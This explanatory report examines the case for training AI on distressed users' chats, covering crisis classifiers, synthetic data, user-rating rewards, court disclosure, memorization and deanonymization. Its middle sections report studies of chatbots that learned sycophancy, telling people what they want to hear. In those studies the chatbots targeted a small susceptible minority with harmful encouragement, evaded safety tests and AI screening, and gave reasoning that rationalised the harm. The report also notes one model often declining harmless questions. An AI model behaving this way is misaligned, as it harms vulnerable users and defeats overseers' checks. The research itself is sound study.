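| 100% | 99% | 500 | 9,995 | 4.8% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 475 | About 1,000 | 32% |

Catching every remaining case would matter greatly to the 25 people who sent those messages but would hardly change the share of flags that are correct. Cutting false alarms by 90% would raise that share sevenfold. Cerebral's detector did well partly because about 0.5% of the messages it screened involved crises, ten times OpenAI's rate. With the same error rates on ChatGPT's traffic, only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

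To reduce false alarms, a classifier has to recognize harmless messages, including jokes, song lyrics, murder mysteries and complaints that a deadline is "killing" someone. Real ordinary messages are valuable because nobody can invent the full range of things people type. Developers also need them to measure specificity. A classifier with 99.9% specificity wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary messages and one with 99.8% flags two, so a developer needs many thousands of messages to tell them apart.

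This weakens the case for training on conversations like Maya's, since many of the messages that reduce false alarms can come from people who are not distressed. A company could collect them from users who agree to share their chats about recipes and spreadsheets.

The harmless messages that are hardest to tell apart from a crisis often come from people who are struggling, such as someone grieving for a friend who died by suicide or describing a crisis that ended years ago. Swaminathan and colleagues tested their detector on messages from the days before a recorded crisis, and it correctly ignored only 12% of those that were not themselves crises. In the October traffic, it correctly ignored 97% of the harmless messages that had passed an initial keyword filter. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the kind and number of ordinary messages in each test.

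A classifier can score very well on an easy test. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter from the health technology company Verily. Its specificity was 99.2% on 1,800 simulated messages, but 85.9% on 794 messages that people had written for a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The filter was built with artificial examples, but it's unclear whether human writing caused the drop, because the datasets also differed in subject. The harmless simulated messages covered subjects like appointments and insurance, while the NVIDIA messages concerned mental health and were probably harder to judge. About 91% of the simulated crisis messages also stated the danger outright, which would have made them easier to catch.

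Even a correct flag does not mean that someone is about to die. The 312 imminent cases at Sahar were about 9% of its suicidal chats. *Text Psychometrics* used a set of Crisis Text Line conversations with a similar split. In 91%, the texter wanted to die but had no plan, means or timeframe, and in 9% the service called for an emergency intervention. The study left out the cases in between, so its 9% is not an estimate for all suicidal texters. If 9% of the 475 correct flags in the example involved imminent danger, that would be about 43 of the 10,470 flags, or roughly one in 240.

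A needless helpline banner does a user little harm, but this many false alarms are harder to accept when a flag lets strangers read the conversation, or lets a company train on it even though the user has refused.

### Comparing real and synthetic training data

Few studies have trained the same model on real and on synthetic data about distress and tested both versions on real text. One of the clearest comparisons is *SynSym* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a classifier to recognize symptoms of depression in social media posts, using three collections of real posts and a synthetic set written by GPT-4o.

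The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Training data | Direct Reddit posts | Long Reddit posts | Short, often figurative tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts from the same collection | 0.811 | 0.643 | 0.603 |
| Synthetic posts only | 0.778 | 0.557 | 0.518 |
| Synthetic posts, then real ones | 0.830 | 0.650 | 0.614 |

Training on synthetic data worked nearly as well as training on real data for posts that named symptoms directly, such as one reporting "suicidal ideation". The gap was wider for the long posts and for tweets like "My mind is quite literally killing me." Kang and colleagues had left figurative language out of the synthetic set because it made the labels less reliable. They also had an AI model rewrite the tweets in plainer, more clinical terms before testing the synthetic-only classifier on them. The classifier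 scored 0.518, and would probably have scored lower on the original tweets.

Synthetic data did better than real data from a different setting. A classifier trained on the direct Reddit posts scored only 0.380 on the tweets, while the synthetic-only classifier scored 0.518. The rewriting makes that comparison unfair, but the synthetic-only classifier also beat classifiers trained on other collections on both kinds of Reddit post. This helps the companies' case in one respect, because if real data is most useful when it comes from the same setting, a chatbot developer would learn more from its own users' conversations than from Reddit or a crisis line.

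The comparison has other limits. The synthetic set contained 18,254 examples, while no real collection had more than 2,003. All three versions of the classifier were built on MentalBERT, a language model already trained on real mental health posts, so even the "synthetic only" version was partly trained on real people's writing. The test used single posts, so it did not measure whether a model can detect danger that builds over an evening.

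In *Synthetic Data Generation with LLM for Improved Depression Prediction* (2024), a model trained only on synthetic data predicted depression scores better than one trained only on real data. A model trained on both did best, with an average error of 3.66 points, compared with 4.06 for the model trained only on synthetic data.

Many favorable results for synthetic data also come from tests on synthetic data. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) surveys such work and identifies only one study that measured performance on real communication, in this case patients' questions about medicines. Few of the questions signalled a serious risk, so GPT-4.1 wrote extra dangerous ones to add to the 5,000 real questions that reviewers had labelled. The additions raised a classifier's F1 score on real questions from 0.78 to 0.85. A suicide classifier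 might benefit from the same approach, using mostly real messages as harmless examples and adding invented messages to the rare dangerous ones. However, medicine questions are much plainer than messages like Maya's.

### Does the chatbot itself need them?

Evidence from classifiers applies only partly to general training. A classifier only has to recognize Maya's distress, while a chatbot also has to write a good reply, and her conversation includes one only if the original reply was good. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that all five chatbots they tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of distress poorly. Real messages might help a model notice such signs, but it would still need examples of good replies from another source.

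*MentalChat16K* (2025) compares chatbots further trained on synthetic counselling conversations, material from real interviews, or both. All three kinds of training generally improved on the original models. Synthetic conversations were highly effective, but ratings by Gemini Pro, one of the AI judges, suggested that real dialogue was crucial for depth and empathy. The raters judged written answers, so the results can't show whether either kind of data would have kept anyone safer.

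Slingshot trained the model behind Ash on de-identified psychotherapy records and experts' annotations. In a test with prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, Ash gave potentially harmful answers 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models. Ash may have done better partly because it avoids answering. When asked very low-risk questions about suicide, such as requests for statistics, it answered directly only about 5% of the time, while three versions of GPT-5 always did. The test also doesn't show whether the therapy records made Ash safer, because Ash differs from the general-purpose models in many other ways. Stamatis and colleagues leave it to future research to determine which parts of its design made the difference.

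A developer could test whether learning from real conversations makes a chatbot safer for people in distress by training two copies of it, one on clinicians' replies to real users' messages and the other on clinicians' replies to invented messages. Clinicians who did not know which copy was which could then judge both on new conversations from people who had agreed to take part. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a comparison.

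## What happens when distressed users' approval becomes the training signal?

A developer can learn from Maya's messages how a person may talk when she is losing hope, and a clinician can then decide what a good reply would be. If the developer uses her thumbs-up as a reward signal, her approval replaces the clinician's judgment, and training pushes the model toward the kinds of replies she liked.

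Training on Maya's approval would probably do no harm, because the reply she approved of was good. But a man who believes his neighbors are spying on him may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees with him. A woman who wants to stop taking her medication may prefer a reply that tells her to trust her instincts. Lonely people may reward flattery even when they recognize it. One user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) wrote that flattery does people no good, but "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it."

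### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it later withdrew, is the best-known case of user ratings contributing to a harmful change in a chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

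OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI believes that adding users' ratings, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes concerned memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

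OpenAI's checks did not prevent the release. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Users' approval had therefore influenced both the model's training and its release. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block its release even when users like it.

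### An experiment with simulated users

A year before OpenAI's explanation, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the same danger under controlled conditions by training chatbots to maximize the approval of simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

RLHF normally needs a choice between two replies to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up concerns only one reply. The researchers therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which needs only single replies marked as good or bad. For each reply, KTO calculates

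r = log(probability of the reply under the new model / its probability under the starting model)

If training has made the reply more likely, *r* is positive. KTO compares *r* with *z*, an estimate of how far the new model has drifted from the starting model on average. Training then tries to increase

σ(β(r − z)) for a reply with a thumbs-up, and σ(β(z − r)) for a reply with a thumbs-down

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same S-shaped curve as in the RLHF formula, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. Training makes approved replies more likely and disliked ones less likely, but the gain shrinks as a reply moves further from the average. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel each further gain less strongly.

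Williams and colleagues repeated this process in rounds. In each round, the chatbot replied to simulated users, and another AI model rated the replies from the users' point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, then trained the chatbot on them. The next round used the new version, so small shifts could accumulate.

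Of their four settings, therapy-talk is the most relevant to distressed users. Its simulated users struggle with problems such as drinking, gambling, theft or violence, and many want permission to give in. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave almost only harmless replies at first. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to provide it within a few rounds. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction, was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.

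Real users would not all reward such advice, so the researchers next made most of the simulated users reward good advice and only a minority reward harmful encouragement. Even when this susceptible minority was just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while treating the others properly. Telling the groups apart let it win approval from both, whereas giving everyone harmful encouragement would have lost it the approval of the other 98%.

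Each message came with a short user profile that helped the chatbot tell susceptible users from the others. The profiles of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on their chatbot therapist. To test whether the profiles mattered, the researchers ran four variations in which half the users were susceptible.

| What distinguished susceptible users | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairly clear hints in their messages, with no profile | The chatbot learned harmful behavior faster than with the original profiles |
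| Faint hints in their messages, with no profile | It struggled to tell users apart after one message but managed after two |
| Nothing at the start of the conversation | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with others |
| A preference for red rather than blue in their profiles | It learned harmful behavior faster than with the original profiles |

The chatbot needed only some feature that correlated with these users' ratings, not a label marking them as vulnerable. A distressed person's messages contain many such features. However, far more than 2% of users were susceptible in these variations, and faint cues might not be enough when such users are rare.

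### Why safety training and standard tests failed

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix public datasets of safe and unsafe answers into the training data, where they made up as much as 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy-talk, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

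They also had GPT-4o-mini screen out harmful conversations before training. Screening often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked reliably. In the therapy-talk setting, the screen caught most of the plainly harmful replies, but the chatbot could learn to encourage harmful behavior from borderline replies that passed. In a setting where the chatbot booked tickets with a faulty tool, screening stopped it from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk customers out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

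Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change even in the most harmful chatbots. When only 2% of users were susceptible, training did not change the scores. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. None of the test prompts resemble messages from a susceptible user of therapy-talk, so they don't trigger the behavior the chatbot shows with such a user.

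The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning of harmful advice. When the researchers had a trained chatbot reason before replying, its reasoning almost always justified such advice as good for the user's well-being.

Newer tests measure manipulation more directly than quiz questions do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behavior change. But a test on ordinary participants could still miss behavior that a model shows only to a small, recognizable minority.

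### How far the experiment applies

The experiment shows that this kind of targeting can happen, but not how often it does in practice. The main chatbot had only 8 billion parameters, and in most runs users' approval was its only reward, whereas OpenAI combines approval with other signals. Williams and colleagues simulated the users because of the cost and the ethical problems of exposing real people to such a chatbot. The simulated users rated every reply, while real people rate few. The 12 problems in therapy-talk did not include suicidal thinking or psychosis.

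The researchers did find a significant rise in harmful behavior when they repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on a current leading model.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the closest newer test in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model, on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

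Before training, the model told 34% of the posters who were at fault that they were not. This figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training. The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who were not about as well as before, but it became more likely to side with both. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The rise was 11 points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and 13 points among those who did not ask.

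In these runs, the model wasn't told what each user wanted and could infer little from the users' opening messages. When Zhang and colleagues stated the user's goal during training, the model's behavior mostly matched what Williams and colleagues had found. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else.

A model may learn to target the users who reward harmful agreement if it can recognize them. Otherwise, it may become more agreeable with everyone, which could harm people who never rated anything. Zhang and colleagues studied everyday conflicts, not suicidal thinking, but a model that agrees too readily is a danger to someone like Maya, who thinks she is a burden.

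Their experiment also used simulated users and a small model, and standard tests again did not detect the change. They checked publicly released models trained for empathy as well. When posters who were at fault had asked for honesty, five of the six usable models took their side more often than the models they were built from did. However, those models differ in many other ways. The researchers had predicted this result for two of them, and one did not clearly show it.

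### What Claude's users approved of

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million real users' conversations on Claude.ai. They found severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and also looked for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead users to believe something false, replace their own moral judgments with the chatbot's, or let the chatbot make personal decisions for them.

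Severe potential was rarer than severe vulnerability. In its summary of the study, Anthropic estimates that it occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. It was more common when users were more vulnerable. In some of the worst cases, Claude replied "CONFIRMED" to users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and the users built further beliefs on each confirmation.

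Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types of disempowerment potential, conversations rated moderate or severe received thumbs-ups at above-average rates. A company that rewarded its model for thumbs-ups alone might therefore encourage such replies.

These results are observational. People choose what to rate, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The study mainly measures the potential for harm, as judged by AI classifiers, rather than actual harm. The ratings comparison also covers everyone whose conversation had this potential, so it does not show that distressed users in particular reward bad replies.

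Developers usually train on the scores of a preference model instead of on raw thumbs-ups. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger sets of these replies. The share of disempowering replies among its picks would rise with set size if the preference model favored them and fall if it scored them lower than other replies, but the share did not change substantially.

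This preference model did better than raw approval appears to, since it did not strongly favor disempowering replies. But it did not reliably steer away from them either, so a developer would need another way to discourage them. The prompts were not typical of real use, and the AI grader that classified the replies was noisy.

### Can a company use the ratings safely?

A developer might reply that the problem is using ratings carelessly. It could have clinicians relabel the conversations, ask users for ratings later, or leave out distressed users' ratings.

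Relabelling lets the developer learn from what the person wrote without learning from what pleased her. A clinician would not approve of the advice to the pharmacist, whatever the pharmacist thought of it. But clinicians often disagree about less obvious cases. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health prompts on eight scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a measure where researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Replies about hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm were among those they disagreed about most.

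Much of the disagreement was a matter of principle. One psychiatrist gave a high mark for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A reward model trained on the average of their marks would learn a standard that neither holds.

These results do not rule out relabelling. The psychiatrists' ratings typically differed from their average by only about half a point on a five-point scale, and the measure of agreement can be low when most replies are of similar quality. Narrower questions may also work better. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), licensed clinicians followed a rigorous procedure for judging how chatbots handle suicide risk, and AI judges' safety ratings aligned with theirs. Clinicians can probably prevent gross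 errors like those in therapy-talk, though Williams and colleagues tested only AI screening. Relabelling still requires consent, because someone has to read the conversation.

Delayed ratings would give people time to find out whether the advice was good. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea with shopping advice. They trained one model on an AI judge's immediate ratings and another on ratings the judge gave after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether a television had the resolution the customer wanted.

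In a study with 200 people, participants at first rated the two models almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After learning whether their purchase met their needs, they rated the first model 2.65 and the second 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first model and 23% with the second.

Bad advice in a crisis is harder to recognize than a bad television. In the Claude data, ratings fell below average when users appeared to regret something they had done on Claude's advice, such as sending a message it had drafted. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave above-average ratings. Waiting to collect ratings might therefore help with regretted messages but not with delusions, unless the user recovers first. People who die cannot give a later rating, and simulating the outcome for a suicidal user is much harder than simulating the outcome of a purchase.

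Zhang and colleagues' results give some support to leaving out distressed users' ratings. When they trained Qwen without any validation-seekers, it became no more likely to excuse people who were at fault. But they knew exactly which simulated users to remove, whereas a company would have to rely on classifiers, which miss some people. Suppose 10% of users reward harmful agreement and a classifier removes four-fifths of them. About 2% of the remaining users would still reward it, the same share that was enough for a model to learn to target such users in therapy-talk.

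Distress also doesn't reliably identify the users whose ratings cause trouble. Maya was suicidal and approved of a good reply, while plenty of calm people want to hear that they are right. If their ratings make a model more agreeable, it will be more agreeable with distressed users too. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking the mix of users in training, or adding some who reward being challenged, but they did not test adding such users. When they tried penalizing the model for taking people's side, the results varied from one training run to the next.

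Leaving these ratings out would also discard distressed users' complaints about bad replies. A company could keep most of that information by asking each user's permission to have a clinician read the conversation, and using the rating only to decide which replies to examine.

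## How can a person be harmed when their conversation is kept and trained on?

A model that learns the wrong lesson from Maya's conversation may harm other people, but most of the risks to Maya herself come from the stored record, which can reach a court, a thief or a contractor even if the company never trains on it. Training adds the chance that a model will repeat her words, and it can also mean the company keeps them longer, as Anthropic does.

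### Therapy messages in court

Jennifer Kamrass, a nurse practitioner, lost her job at the hospital company AdventHealth in 2021, when she was nearly nine months pregnant. She began writing about her marriage, finances and self-esteem to a therapist on Talkspace, a service AdventHealth had provided as an employee benefit. As Proof News recounts, she then filed a pregnancy discrimination claim, and her therapist agreed to testify for her. AdventHealth's lawyers obtained a court order for her Talkspace records and produced a transcript of every word she had typed to the therapist.

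The judge ruled for AdventHealth, finding too little support for the discrimination claim. It isn't clear that the messages affected the outcome, but her former employer had still read them. A therapist who saw her in an office might have had only a few sentences of notes to hand over. De-identification would not have helped, because Talkspace needed to know whose messages they were to provide therapy.

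US federal courts recognize a privilege for confidential conversations with licensed therapists, though patients can lose it by making their mental health part of a lawsuit. Conversations with a chatbot have no equivalent protection. A Washington Post review found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years, as Waldvogel and De Vynck report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*. The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence police and lawyers collect never becomes public.

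A teenager, R.K.C., sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over harm to his mental health. Defense lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a message asking what his father meant by a remark about a possible settlement. His lawyers say the logs did not affect the outcome of the case.

The Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* reports that many of the transcripts in the Post's review came from users' own devices. A company could not have prevented this by promptly deleting its own copy. Requests to companies are still few but growing. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

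Two federal courts disagreed in February 2026 about whether material people prepare with a chatbot for their own legal cases is protected from disclosure. A New York judge refused protection to a criminal defendant, while a Michigan judge granted it to a woman representing herself (Cleary Gottlieb, *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, 2026). The defendant's lawyer had not asked him to use Claude, which counted against him, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2026). Neither ruling would help Maya, because she was not preparing a legal case.

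### The order to keep deleted chats

A lawsuit can also expose people outside it. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because those chats might contain a disproportionate share of the evidence. Someone who wrote about suicide that June and then deleted the chat could not have made OpenAI erase it.

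OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). But MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the company agreed to keep data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

The publishers also wanted to examine the chats, first seeking 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business customers. OpenAI later proposed to hand over only relevant conversations, arguing that 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant to the case.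 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

OpenAI later estimated that 0.05% of messages show possible signs of suicidal thinking. If that rate also held for this sample, the 20 million conversations would contain at least 10,000 such messages. The risk to each person who wrote one is small, because the chats go to lawyers and experts rather than to the public. But these users had no part in the dispute and no practical way to keep their conversations out of it.

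### Thieves, search engines and reviewers

In October 2020, patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, began to receive emails demanding €200 in bitcoin. An intruder had stolen records on roughly 33,000 people, including therapists' notes. The extortionist had first demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth about €450,000, from Vastaamo, and published some patients' notes online when the company refused to pay. Vastaamo went bankrupt in 2021. In 2024 a Finnish court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of the crimes and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison.

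Most health data leaks don't appear to end this way. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) cites a US study that found no cases of patients being re-identified or harmed after leaks and hacks exposed more than 90 million health records between 2019 and 2021. But that study could not count unreported harms, and a person being blackmailed over a therapy record has good reason to stay silent. A leak of chat logs could also do more harm than the leak of Vastaamo's notes, because chat logs contain people's own words.

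Conversations can be exposed without being stolen. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI's privacy risks go well beyond memorization, cites reports that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations and that 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, had been exposed on Google. Users had pressed a button to share a chat, and many did not realize that strangers could then find it by searching.

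Another risk is that a human reviewer will recognize a user or leak the conversation. The contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies do not see usernames, and most will never recognize anyone. But in 2019 a contractor let the Belgian broadcaster VRT hear more than a thousand recordings from Google's voice assistant, and its journalists located some of the speakers from addresses mentioned in the recordings. The work can also hurt reviewers. Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of abuse and self-harm for an OpenAI safety filter told Time in 2023 that the work had left them mentally scarred.

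Reviewing conversations can also protect people. After a ChatGPT user in Florida repeatedly described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend, OpenAI contacted the FBI, and the man later pleaded guilty. This is a reason for trained staff to read a small number of dangerous conversations, but it doesn't justify showing contractors thousands of other conversations to improve the product.

### How models memorize

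In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, this time of ChatGPT's outputs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) notes that the logs date from before OpenAI had a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. A model that can reproduce a news article might also reproduce a private conversation.

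To test for memorization, researchers typically give a model the opening of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the real text. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) call a name extractable if the model, given the words that preceded it in training, assigns it a higher probability than any other continuation of the same length. This test finds only part of what a model has retained. It also assumes that an attacker already has the preceding text, which few strangers would.

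Models can memorize text from their training data, and other people can then extract it. In 2021 researchers extracted passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that appeared in only one training document. Later work found that larger models memorize more, that models memorize more of the text that is repeated in their training data, and that prompting a model with a longer opening from a passage extracts more memorized text. In 2023 a team spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data.

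*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects by planting passages, biographies and chats in the training data of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. Each item appeared up to 256 times. The models began to recall Wikipedia passages word for word at about 16 copies, though a more sensitive measure detected traces at four. The larger models memorized text after fewer repetitions. Models trained on five times as much other text memorized less, because the planted items made up a smaller share of the data.

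Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) is one copy per 6.25 billion. At the same density, a modern training set of 15 trillion tokens would need 2,400 copies. This is a rough guide, since leading chatbots have many more than 8 billion parameters and so memorize more readily. But it suggests that a model is unlikely to reproduce a conversation word for word if it appears only once in pre-training.

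When text appears in training also affects how easily it can be extracted. When Wei and colleagues planted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten it. Text planted in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout. Developers usually fine-tune on conversations after pre-training, so there is little later training to make the model forget them.

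### Fine-tuning on private records

Fine-tuning sets are also much smaller than pretraining sets, and developers often train on them several times. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters to diagnose illnesses from 10,000 real hospital records. They gave the models the opening of each record and checked whether the output contained 30 consecutive tokens that matched the rest of the record. This happened in 2% to 5% of outputs when the opening was 50 tokens long, and in 28% to 31% when it was 500. Without fine-tuning, the same models reached 7% to 9% on the longer openings, probably because medical records contain many stock phrases.

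Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on records they had deliberately left identifiable, so their test was close to a worst case. The model reproduced 3,192 identifiers in 10,000 outputs, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names, some of which may have been doctors' names. Reviewers also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 98 sensitive details that the usual definitions of an identifier do not cover, such as family relationships and histories of substance use. Removing names before training would have prevented many of the leaks, but probably not most of those 98.

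The result may be milder when a developer scores the model only on its answers and uses Maya's message as context. Szep and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on German hospital documents in which names appeared only in the input. The models did leak names, but fine-tuning did not consistently increase the leaks. Given the preceding text and the first letter of the name, a model with 1 billion parameters made 25 correct completions before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, although both totals covered just 15 different names. A related model with 8 billion parameters made fewer correct completions after fine-tuning than before.

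Szep and colleagues also found that a name's frequency explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often they could extract it. They suspect that the name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more. Unusual details are particularly risky because a model can predict a rare fact only by retaining it, whereas it can predict common phrases from general patterns.

There is less evidence on conversations themselves. *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on 1,000 raw customer dialogues frequently reproduced users' preferences, such as price range and type of food. The test let the model choose from a list of options, which is easier than recalling them unaided. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that openly released models readily repeat data from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Searching for near-identical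 text would have missed at least nine-tenths of the repeated data.

A model is probably very unlikely to reproduce one ordinary conversation among billions of documents. The chance is higher if a developer fine-tunes a large model repeatedly on a few thousand crisis conversations. It may also be higher for someone who confides in a chatbot for months, because if the developer makes a separate training example from each reply, their opening messages appear in every example. Nobody outside the companies can quantify the chance in either case. Even when a model repeats a passage, someone has to recognize whose it is.

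### Why removing names is not enough

Identifying people from their stories used to take a skilled investigator many hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads a description of an anonymous person, searches the web and proposes a name, for $1 to $4 per profile. They tested it on users of the forum Hacker News and on interviews in which scientists described their work to an Anthropic chatbot. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched a larger set of these interviews. Nobody outside Anthropic knows who gave them, so Wen and Li also wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people, for which they could check the answers.

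*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) studies a different attack, in which a chatbot company tries to match anonymous chats to known users' accounts. The researchers used real conversations from WildChat, the research collection of ChatGPT chats, and compared the subject and style of each anonymous chat with those of older chats.

| Study | Text | Result | Main limit |
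|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News profiles with names and links removed | 67% identified; 90% of the names proposed were right | These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 real interviews with scientists | 9 identified | The scientists discussed their past research; people judged the matches |
| Wen and Li | 822 artificial interviews | 47% to 48% identified by the best systems | Everyone portrayed had a public web page |
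| Wen and Li | 1,250 real interviews | 43 matched (3.4%) | No list of true identities to check against |
| Pham and colleagues | Real WildChat conversations | Up to about 10% of known users linked to at least one chat | The attacker needs older chats, and wrongly links 10% of unknown users |

Maya is probably harder to find than a scientist who describes a published project, since a stranger may find nothing online about her layoff. But a former colleague could recognize her without searching, and the company already has her other chats to compare. Pham and colleagues' result is the most relevant to promises such as Anthropic's to separate conversations from user IDs, because the typical WildChat conversation they used had only 45 words from the user, and a long confession contains much more to match.

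Masking names offered limited protection. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews that AI systems had been able to identify, and at least one system still identified 85% of those interviews. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the systems' average accuracy, though some systems treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Pham and colleagues found that software for rewriting chats made almost no difference.

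Psychiatric stories are also hard to anonymize because the events that identify a patient may also explain the illness. *Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026) compared two ways of rewriting published psychiatric cases. Five psychiatrists read each original and rated how easily someone could trace the new versions to the patient, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 3 meant that a knowledgeable insider plausibly could. Ordinary AI rewriting averaged 2.8. The second method, which mapped each case's symptoms, treatments and timing and then changed the surrounding life events, averaged 1.5. In a separate test on ten cases, psychiatrists diagnosed the rewritten versions about as accurately as the originals.

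That is encouraging for research on diagnosis. But a classifier could learn partly from the life events in Maya's opening. If a developer changes them enough to hide her identity, her conversation may become less useful.

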